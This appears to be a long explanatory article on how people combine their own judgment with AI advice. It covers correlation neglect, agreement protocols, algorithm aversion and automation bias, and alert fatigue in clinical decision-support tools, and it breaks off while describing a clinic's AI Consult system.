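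### Counting the same evidence twice

Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. Amine Bennouna, who has worked on two studies of it, compares an AI that repeats a person's own thinking to "an echo chamber" in WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*. Amin and colleagues built correlation neglect into their model of joint decisions. They split the effect of AI assistance into a gain and a penalty:

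improvement over the person alone = v(A|H) − penalty for misusing the AI

The AI makes a person's decisions worse whenever the penalty for using it imperfectly is larger than the gain from using it. Someone who used it perfectly would incur no penalty, so it could never make their decisions worse.

To see when that happens, Amin and colleagues imagine a large pool of small clues about some unknown quantity. The person and the AI each have some of the clues, and a more capable AI has more of them. Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how good each source is but treats the two as independent, so shared clues count twice.

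The table shows the formulas' results when overlap is two-thirds and the person's clues are as informative as the background knowledge everyone starts with. The figures are average squared errors, so lower is better.

| AI's strength relative to the person | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, double-counting | Person with AI, using it perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
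| Equally strong | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.25 times as strong | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.465 | 0.432 |

The weak AI makes the person's decisions slightly worse, even though it has information the person lacks. An AI as strong as the person improves those decisions, and the pair does better than either alone. The strongest AI's advice also helps, but the person would do better to let the AI decide.

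This sequence of harm, complementarity and automation is the pattern for intermediate overlap, which here means between 50% and 75%. With less overlap, even a weak AI helps, because most of its clues are new to the person, and the pair remains the best option until the AI becomes strong enough to do better alone. With more overlap, the pair is never the best option. The person should decide alone until the AI becomes the better of the two, and then the AI should decide alone. (The 50% limit is general, while the upper limit depends on how much the person knows beyond the common background.)

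If the AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way, the AI alone eventually does better than the pair, whatever the overlap. The person's own clues matter less and less, while double-counting continues to distort the result. Amin and colleagues attribute this entirely to misuse, since a perfect user would never do worse than the AI alone. People who learned to tell new evidence from old could therefore delay the point at which they make the result worse. In the model, overlap stays fixed as the AI improves, which is reasonable if the AI gets better at using the same kind of data. If the AI gained a new sensor, or doctors spent more time on what it cannot observe, overlap could fall and the pair could remain worthwhile for longer.

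### Radiologists with an AI they underused

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for these mistakes among professionals. In an experiment first reported in 2023, they asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with the AI's estimated probabilities of disease added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added. Most of the medical conditions involved have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists.

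The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, even though they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. Seeing the estimates made them more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. It also helped them when they were unsure themselves and harmed their accuracy when they were confident. The radiologists had information of their own to contribute, because the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve their accuracy.

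Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists might have combined the information. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its estimate as independent of their own reading, even though both came partly from the same image. A radiologist who only gave the AI too little weight would still benefit from it, though less than possible, but treating the estimates as independent allows the AI to make a radiologist's judgment worse.

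The researchers then worked out who should handle each case, given how the radiologists actually behaved. They assigned most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI. If the radiologists had combined the information correctly, many more cases would have gone to the two together. So the finding supports dividing cases only as long as radiologists keep making these mistakes. It also comes from a single image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays, and the thresholds for a newer system could be quite different.

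One response is to show advice mainly where it is likely to correct something. The German screening software does not send an alert to confirm a concern the radiologist has already raised, so the radiologist has no agreement to count twice. Forbes India's *Designing AI that keeps human decision-makers in mind* describes a test of a related idea by Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin, in which participants made 25 simulated hiring decisions. Those who got recommendations only where people were likely to be unsure or mistaken decided more accurately than those who used an ordinary predictive algorithm or had no help.

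### How much overlap there is in practice

Correlation neglect matters less where a person and an AI know different things. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier model and applied it to data from ChatBench, a study in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's response. The estimated overlap was about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning, all well below the level at which the model predicts harm.

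The workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with the AI's help. Their main mistake was to give its information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. They did not completely ignore the overlap between its information and their own (complete correlation neglect), but the data do not show how far they allowed for it. So people do not always make the radiologists' mistakes in the same proportions. That makes sense, because two readers of one X-ray share far more evidence than a worker and a language model answering an ethics question.

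Kong and colleagues also examined the questions on which a worker's first answer differed from the AI's. Workers ended up with GPT-4o's answer on 70% of them. A simulated rule, which weighed the worker's stated confidence against the AI's accuracy on that question, followed GPT-4o on 92% and raised overall accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. That is still below the 88.4% that GPT-4o achieved alone. With the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, the rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers. The researchers' explanation is that the workers could read the AI's reasoning and judge whether it made sense, while the rule had only two numbers. (The rule also had an advantage that no worker had, since its figure for the AI's accuracy came from up to 50 attempts at each question.)

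These results support part of the premise. When the AI is much stronger than the person, the person should give way in most disagreements, and resisting lowers accuracy. With the weaker AI, what the workers gained from a disagreement depended on the reasons behind it. An interface that showed only a final answer would have hidden those reasons.

### What conversation can and cannot settle

If a person and an AI can talk, they might be able to turn a disagreement into a better answer. The economist Robert Aumann published the classic result, the agreement theorem, in 1976. It concerns two perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs and then observe different things. If their resulting probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal.

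In the example of the doctor and the AI, both begin at 43%, but a perfectly rational pair would revise that estimate after exchanging numbers. If the doctor knows the AI has seen the test, she can work out from its 43% that it must also have found a sign that triples the odds. The AI can make the same inference about her, and both move to 69%. Exchanging numbers is enough here because each can infer the missing evidence from the other's number.

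People can agree without having pooled all their evidence, as economists have known since 1982. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two bits, which can be pictured as fair coins. Alice sees one coin and Bob sees the other, and they want to know whether the coins show different faces. Neither can tell from one coin, so both put the chance at 50%. They agree immediately, and repeating their estimates would not help. If they told each other what they had seen, they would know the answer.

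People are not perfectly rational, and a doctor and a software model do not start with identical beliefs. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces perfect rationality with the weaker requirement that each party's estimates be calibrated, given what the other has just reported. The model estimates the probability that a patient is sick, the doctor replies with her own estimate, the model revises its estimate, and they continue until the two are close. For the doctor to be calibrated, the patient must turn out to be sick in 60% of the cases in which the model estimates 40% and she replies with 60%.

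Under this requirement, disagreement improves accuracy. When the outcome occurs in 60% of cases, an estimate of 40% has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.6² + 0.4 × 0.4², or 0.28, while the doctor's estimate of 60% has an average squared error of 0.24. The reduction of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 gap between the estimates, and the same relationship holds for any gap. Each round of real disagreement therefore makes the latest estimate more accurate, and longer conversations bring larger gains. The conversation must eventually end because the error cannot fall below zero.

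The same reasoning limits how long the conversations last. In all but a fraction δ of cases, the parties' estimates come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. To come within 10 percentage points in 90% of cases, they might need up to 1,000 rounds. A typical conversation could be far shorter than this worst case, but the limit does not guarantee one short enough for a busy clinic. If the parties state only the action they favour, such as which treatment to order, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), where ε now measures how much worse each considers the other's choice.

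The 2025 paper adds a condition under which exchanging estimates is as good as sharing data. Whenever some combination of both parties' information would predict better than guessing the average, at least one party must be able to do slightly better than the average with its own information. The two coins don't meet this condition because neither helps with the prediction on its own. When the condition holds, the parties can match the best predictor that uses both sets of data within a chosen class, such as linear formulas. This is useful when a doctor cannot put an observation, such as how a patient reacts to touch, into a form the software can use.

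Both protocols require the parties to learn the right answer after each case. Otherwise, a doctor cannot discover that when the model has just estimated 40%, her own predictions of 60% come true only 45% of the time. A hospital that installs a conversational adviser but never tells its staff how cases turned out cannot count on these guarantees.

### Why no fixed rule is safe

A rule such as averaging the two estimates or following the more confident party would settle disagreements more quickly, but *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no such rule is safe in every situation. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions, scored by the share of right answers, where each party gives a calibrated probability and a fixed, deterministic rule turns the two probabilities into an answer. The rule's designer cannot assume that the parties are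 independent and has no data on how their estimates relate to each other and to the truth. Under these conditions, a rule can guarantee never to do worse than the less accurate party only if it always follows the same party, except that it may follow the other party when that party is completely certain.

An invented group of 150 patients shows how sensible rules can fail.

| Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients | Number who are sick |
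|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| 80% | 40% | 20 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 20 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 30 | 20 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. Each gives an 80% chance of being sick to 100 patients, of whom 80 are sick, and a 40% chance to the other 50, of whom 20 are sick. Alone, either would diagnose 110 of the 150 patients correctly. Averaging their estimates gets only 90 right, because every patient on whom they disagree gets 60% and is diagnosed as sick, when all of those patients are healthy. Following whichever of them is more confident also gets 90 right.

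Someone who had seen this table would get 140 right, because they would know that disagreement means the patient is healthy and that two estimates of 40% mean the patient is probably sick. They couldn't learn this from either estimate alone. A calibrated estimate of 80% is right on average across all the cases that receive it, but it can be badly wrong for the cases where the other party disagrees.

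The theorem is about guarantees, so it does not show that averaging or voting usually fails. The hybrid confirmation tree performed well on real data. Peng and colleagues identify two things that make combinations work elsewhere. One is independence, as when jurors reach their verdicts separately and the majority is more reliable than any single juror. Nobody can guarantee independence between a person and an AI that have learned from similar material. The other is a record of past cases that includes both parties' estimates and the truth. The theorem also allows one party to decide while the other steps in only to correct obvious errors, but the party that steps in must be certain, and even a calibrated 95% confidence is not enough for a guarantee.

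Byun and Wilder (2026) find in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that a cautious person can be sure of gaining from an AI of unclear quality if its predictions have some minimum connection with the truth and its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as the person's. When one tends to guess too high where the other guesses too low, the gap between them helps locate the truth. When both tend to err in the same direction, the person can be sure of a gain only if the AI is good enough, and the person's judgment poor enough, to outweigh the shared error.

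Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction on forecasting and social science questions. Telling a model to focus on factors others may have missed weakened this tendency but did not reliably remove it. This is a problem for seamless teaming because an AI that thinks more like its user will agree more often, and its agreement will be less useful.

### Conflict in teams

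Research on human teams distinguishes task conflict, which is disagreement about how best to do the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal animosity. According to *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026), relationship conflict typically damages a team's performance, while task conflict can help if people manage it constructively. Task conflict can turn into relationship conflict when someone takes a technical objection as personal criticism. Trying to eliminate all conflict would therefore remove some that is useful, but a team that welcomes every argument may end up with personal animosity.

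Matthews and colleagues propose that conflict with an AI depends on what the person takes the AI to be. People who see it as an advanced tool treat a disagreement as a technical matter. They can compare what evidence each side used and how much weight each gave it, and may find that the AI had evidence they lacked. People who see the AI as something like a colleague may interpret the same disagreement as a lack of support or a breach of its role. More data may not settle such a dispute, and the researchers suggest that talking about goals and expectations would work better. They call their theory preliminary because few studies have examined humanlike conflict with AI systems.

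When operators disagreed with older forms of automation, they commonly ignored the machine and relied on their own judgment. This is quick and feels smooth, but the operator loses the machine's help in the cases where it was right and never learns when to trust it. Forcing the operator to accept the machine's answer, however, may turn a technical disagreement into resentment.

### When disagreement is noise

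Some disagreements are wasteful. If a language model gives a different answer each time someone asks it the same question, a person's disagreement with its latest answer may be due only to chance. Repeating the question is an easy way to find out. Other conflicts come from a misunderstanding, as when a radiologist marks every abnormality on a scan while the software marks only those that look like cancer. Both sets of marks may be correct, and a clearer instruction would prevent the conflict.

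A disagreement is also hardly worth discussing when one side has nothing to add. Swapping the roles in the same formula gives v(H|A) = v(A,H) − v(A), the value of the person's information to someone who already has the AI's. This value was close to zero on the short factual questions that Xu and colleagues set aside because GPT-5-mini answered nearly all of them correctly. A person who disagreed with the model on one of these questions learned that they were probably mistaken, but had little reason to argue.

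A team can learn how often the person or the AI is right when they disagree by recording each disagreement and checking the outcome later. In the ten datasets used to study the hybrid confirmation tree, the AI was wrong in about 38% of its disagreements with a person.

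## Trust and reliance: whether doubt should be removed

People's doubt about an AI adviser can improve decisions even when the AI is more accurate than they are, if they mostly refuse advice that is wrong. The third premise of the argument for seamless teaming is that this doubt should be removed, because refusing a more accurate adviser will usually do harm. That would be true if people refused advice at random.

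### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers have used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, and the state of being at risk. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) cleared up much of this confusion by treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They separate both from trustworthiness, which is how capable the system is of doing what the person needs.

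People can trust a system too much or too little. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. But in paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of their benefit.

A sceptical radiologist may still accept an alert, and an operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance, because people who don't rely on the system often have to rely on themselves. When a navigation aid made mistakes, drivers' trust and reliance fell more in a city they knew than in one they didn't. In another experiment that Lee and See describe, people were more confident in their own ability than in an automated system that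 was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

Designers can raise trust in a system without improving it. Lee and See cite studies in which a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust an interface more. Such methods would remove doubt about a bad adviser as easily as doubt about a good one. Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

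Researchers describe appropriate trust partly in terms of calibration and resolution. Trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's capability. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in that capability. Suppose a radiologist expects her software to be right on 90% of scans. It is right on 99% of scans from new machines and 81% from old ones, and she sees equal numbers of each. Her trust is correct on average, but she doubts the software too much on scans from new machines and too little on scans from old ones. Reassuring her would make her doubt it even less on the scans from old machines, where she should doubt it more.

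### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people doubt algorithms too much. In five experiments, people could bet on forecasts made by a statistical model or by a person. Three experiments used forecasts of how well business students had done on their course, based on their applications. The other two used forecasts of how US states ranked by number of airline passengers.

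In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 361 participants into four groups. One group saw the model make forecasts for 15 students and learned the right answer after each. Another made its own forecasts and learned the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast that came close enough.

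The model was the better bet in all five experiments. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about business students and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the experiments, 741 participants saw both the model and a person make forecasts. Of these, 83% saw the model do better, but this group was among the least likely to choose it. Among those who had seen the model do better, the reluctance was still statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

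Participants who had expected more from a "sophisticated" model were right to lose some confidence in it. In the first experiment, its forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so fewer than one in five were close enough to pay. But participants' own forecasts would have earned only $1.38. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a person err clearly lowered confidence in the person in only one. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the person chose the person.

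A later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), suggests a fairly easy way to reduce this reluctance. It reports experiments showing that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This may get more people to use a good model, but it won't necessarily make them better at spotting its mistakes.

### Algorithm appreciation

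Other experiments found the opposite preference. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. (Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of many people's estimates.) Participants made an estimate, saw the advice and could then revise. The researchers measured how far they moved towards it:

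weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. When 202 people guessed from a photograph how heavy a man was, they gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 if it was attributed to "an algorithm" and 0.30 if the same advice was attributed to other people. The figures were 0.37 and 0.21 for predicting the popularity of songs, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predicting whether one stranger would find another attractive. The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a society for the study of decision making, to predict the result for attraction. On average, the academics expected people to prefer the human advice.

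These findings conflict less than the names "aversion" and "appreciation" suggest. Logg and colleagues note that participants in the 2015 experiments who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the person. The aversion appeared after people saw the model make mistakes, and nobody in the photograph experiment saw the algorithm's record. When people chose between an algorithm and another participant as their adviser, 75% picked the algorithm, but the preference was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate, so part of what looks like distrust of algorithms is confidence in one's own judgment. Later researchers have examined how far the preference depends on the task, the subject and the incentives.

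Both sets of results give the third premise some support. Even people who preferred the algorithm gave its advice too little weight. Someone who receives an estimate from one randomly chosen person should generally move about halfway towards it, and advice that averages many people's estimates deserves more weight. National security professionals who made forecasts for their work gave the algorithm even less weight than lay people did, and this made them less accurate. But in the photograph experiment, the advice was 163 pounds and the man weighed 164. Doubt can only do harm when advice is almost perfect, so the experiment cannot show how useful doubt is when the advice is wrong.

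### Automation bias

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment on what happens when an adviser fails. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target, watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever an event required a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right, so they could have caught every mistake.

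Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while those with it missed 2.44. Missing a problem because the system is silent is called an omission error. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. Following a wrong instruction is called a commission error.

The aid still improved overall performance. Students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right among the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, but about 6 fewer among the 12 that it got wrong. An employer who looked only at the total could easily overlook these new errors.

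The students relied too much on the aid even though they trusted it less than it deserved. They thought it had announced about 81% of the events, when it had announced 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. A manager who saw only their ratings might have decided they needed reassurance. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the tasks made more errors of both kinds.

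In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students. Those with the usual training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those told they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Those taught about automation bias and the errors it causes followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member. None of these remedies reduced omission errors.

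Professional pilots make such errors too. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, imposing accountability on them did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may feel more accountable to begin with, so it does not show that the feeling made them check. The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there.

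A person with limited attention may do best to check a reliable system only occasionally, even though some failures will get through. According to Lee and See, operators whose only task was to watch an automated system caught almost all of its failures, while operators with several tasks caught fewer.

### A chatbot that was secretly wrong

The students on the simulator used a simple warning system, whereas Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people using a chatbot that could explain itself. They ran three preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Including a small extra online sample, these had 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers.

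Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question on the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short and confident explanation.

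In the first experiment, the 121 people who worked without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. The 238 who had access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly, a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 14 (the paper's summary gives 15). These figures include the nearly half of questions on which people with access chose not to consult the chatbot.

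Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased. In the third experiment, where people rated each answer separately, they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

The table shows how often people followed the chatbot's answer when they consulted it. In the first experiment, the last column comes from people who had no access to the chatbot. In the other two, it comes from a single question that people answered without it.

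| Experiment and condition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right answers without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% |
| 2, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% |
| 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% |

The second experiment had 485 participants. The time limit made them less accurate but did not significantly change how well they distinguished the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure answered correctly 71.3% of the time when it was right and 12.1% of the time when it was wrong. People without the chatbot answered correctly 32.6% of the time.

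In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the other participants and followed right advice slightly more often. Their judgment improved, since greater suspicion alone would have made them reject more right advice too. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it does not show which of them helped.

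Wrong advice still lowered accuracy despite the improvement. With pay and feedback, people got 45.5% right when the chatbot was wrong, up from 30.7% without them. But pay and feedback raised accuracy without the chatbot even more, from 42.4% to 64.2%, so the gap between having a wrong chatbot and having none grew from about 12 points to about 19.

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender". People who trusted AI more were more prone to it, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less prone. But the high rates at which people followed wrong advice may exaggerate the effect. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that people find most tempting anyway, and more than half of the answers people gave without it were wrong. Someone who had already thought of that answer before seeing the chatbot agree would count as having followed it. The fall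 in accuracy, from 45.8% without the chatbot to 31.5% when it gave wrong answers, is a better measure of the harm.

Participants also had no warning that the chatbot would be wrong half the time, so they could not have known how much to rely on it, and Hullman and colleagues' objection applies. Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender is not inherently irrational, because deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice. Even this unreliable chatbot helped somewhat. Assuming it was right exactly half the time, people with access to it in the first experiment averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for those without it.

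The experiments used one kind of puzzle in a single session, which Shaw and Nave list among their limitations. People might behave differently with questions from their own profession, or after months of using the same system.

### When doubt pays

How much doubt is worth depends on the adviser's accuracy and on which advice people reject. For a choice between two options, where rejecting one means choosing the other,

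accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here p is the adviser's accuracy, and a and b are the shares of its right and wrong advice that the person follows. The first term counts right advice the person accepts, and the second counts wrong advice the person rejects. For someone with no doubt, a and b are both 1.

Suppose a person follows 95% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, the person's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86%, so doubt raises accuracy by 6 points compared with always following the advice. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, the person's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 93%, so doubt lowers it by about 2 points. The person is equally good at judging advice in both cases, but 71% of their refusals are correct with the first adviser and only 34% with the second, because the second gives more right advice that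 they can reject by mistake.

The next table compares this person with someone who rejects a tenth of all advice at random and with a better judge, who rejects half of the wrong advice but only 1% of the right advice.

| Adviser's accuracy (and that of someone who follows everything) | Rejects 10% at random | Rejects 5% of right and 50% of wrong advice | Rejects 1% of right and 50% of wrong advice |
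|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 77% | 79% |
| 80% | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| 90% | 82% | 91% | 94% |
| 95% | 86% | 93% | 97% |
| 99% | 89% | 95% | 98.5% |

Random doubt always makes things worse if the adviser is right more than half the time. The third premise is correct about this kind of doubt. Selective doubt helps as long as

(1 − b) ÷ (1 − a) > p ÷ (1 − p)

If an adviser is right N times as often as it is wrong, a person's doubt helps only when they are more than N times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. N is 4 for an adviser with 80% accuracy, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. The person in the example is ten times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, so their doubt stops helping when the adviser's accuracy reaches about 91%.

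Skitka's students came close to this break-even point. If they had followed the aid every time, they would have been right on the 88 of the 100 events that it handled correctly. They responded correctly to about 83 of those and to between 5 and 6 of the other 12, for a total of 88.7. Their independence therefore gained them less than one correct response per 100 events, although some of their failures on the 88 were probably slips unrelated to doubt.

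The people with pay and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment were 5.4 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. If they had kept the same habits with a better chatbot, their doubt would have stopped helping at an accuracy of 84% at most. Without pay and feedback, the limit would have been about 62%. (The real limits would be lower, because these questions had more than two possible answers and people who rejected a wrong one did not always find the right one.)

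In all these figures, every mistake counts equally. If catching one of the adviser's errors did ten times as much good as rejecting one piece of good advice did harm, doubting a 95% accurate adviser would be worthwhile for a person who was only about twice as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice.

### Learning which advice to doubt

The useful aim is therefore to help people tell right advice from wrong. In the Wharton Executive Education article *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes a good AI system as one that "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". In the formula, that means a high a and a low b.

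*Trust is a two way street* reviews research that found little or no connection between an adviser's confidence and accuracy, although people expect confident advisers to be more accurate. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments sounded confident whether it was right or wrong, so people could not judge its accuracy from its tone. An AI's stated probability can be more useful if someone has checked it against the truth.

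The other sign is agreement. Earlier research summarised by Jaquiery and Yeung found that people give more weight to advisers who are more accurate, but also to advisers who tend to agree with them. Relying on agreement is reasonable for someone who is usually right and has no other evidence about the adviser. It fails when the person and the adviser make the same mistakes. On the reflection test, a person who judged the chatbot by agreement would have trusted it most on the questions where both gave the same tempting wrong answer.

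Information about where the system fails is more helpful. Lee and See recommend showing people its past performance, how that performance varies with the situation, and intermediate results that they can follow. In one study they cite, teaching air traffic controllers how a decision aid's reliability varied by situation made their trust in it more appropriate. In another, pilots who knew that a tool for predicting aircraft movements was imperfect divided their attention better between its predictions and the raw data. Once the radiologist knows that her software does badly on scans from old machines, she can check those scans more carefully and accept its advice on the others more readily.

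Trust also depends on how predictable a system's faults are. In studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with erratic results damaged trust more than a large, constant one, because people could learn to work around the constant fault. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if people can understand when to rely on it. This trade-off becomes less attractive as the gap in capability grows.

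People also need examples of the adviser's mistakes, which requires outcome feedback. Someone who learns the right answer in 100 cases will see about 20 errors from an adviser that is 80% accurate, but only about one from an adviser that is 99% accurate. As an adviser improves, people need to be better at spotting its errors to add anything, but they have fewer errors to learn from.

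## Workflow friction: where removing it improves decisions

The fourth premise of the argument for seamless teaming is that effort and interruption are obstacles to good decisions. People can judge advice only if they read it, and they often don't when that takes too much effort. The best evidence that effort is an obstacle comes from medical systems, several of which seem to have improved decisions by making advice quicker to get. These systems still interrupt clinicians, though mostly where a mistake seems likely.

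### How effort spoils advice

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, learned this from successive versions of a tool called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who treat almost everything after three years of training and a one-year internship. In the first version, a clinical officer could click a button in the patient's electronic record to get a language model's comments on the visit. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases, rated 85 of the comments better than neutral and found none unsafe. But staff used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct and useful comments, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025).

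Advice can arrive too late. While designing the second version of its tool, Penda tried running the model only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinical officer had often explained the next steps to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking them back. The second version therefore checks each part of the record as soon as the officer finishes typing it. Penda also prioritized speed over the better answers that slower reasoning models can give on hard questions. Even so, responses slowed when many clinicians used the tool at once, and engineers had to rework the code to bring the average response time below three seconds.

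The AI's advice can also be in a separate program. In the German breast screening study PRAIM, radiologists could read each scan in their usual software or in a viewer that showed the AI's results. Eisemann and colleagues learned that some radiologists read the scans tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then read the rest in their usual software, where they couldn't see AI alerts. One likely reason was that the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once for part of the study. Another was that marks made in one viewer didn't display properly in the other, which made consensus conferences awkward. Neither reason involves distrust of the AI, but the limit on enlarging images may have kept its alerts from some of the scans that most needed them.

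Some messages reach the wrong person or come at the wrong stage. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital alert that tells physicians to verify a patient's home medications, but it goes off if they open the task before the pharmacist has finished. Other messages repeat what the clinician already knows. One of Penda's clinicians complained of still getting red warnings about injected drugs after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep pills down.

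### Alert fatigue

Clinicians stop paying attention to warnings that come too often, a problem known as alert fatigue. The standard example is software that warns prescribers when two drugs may interact. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) reports that clinicians in different health systems overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings, with a median of 87%. At one large academic medical centre, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check found 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted the new version more readily.

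A high override rate does not prove that clinicians are tired or careless. An override may be a justified decision or a response to a duplicate message, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out. At the hospital with 48 alerts per admission, a fully attentive clinician might have overridden 92% of them, but would have had to read all 48 to find the four useful ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians dismiss useful alerts too.

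Some evidence suggests that the number of alerts matters. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. But nurses who get more alerts may also have sicker patients and less time, so the comparison does not show that the alerts caused the difference.

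### AI Consult with and without encouragement

The second version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in January 2025, checks every visit in the background and grades its warnings. A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red warning pops up when the patient may be in danger. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but does not have to change anything.

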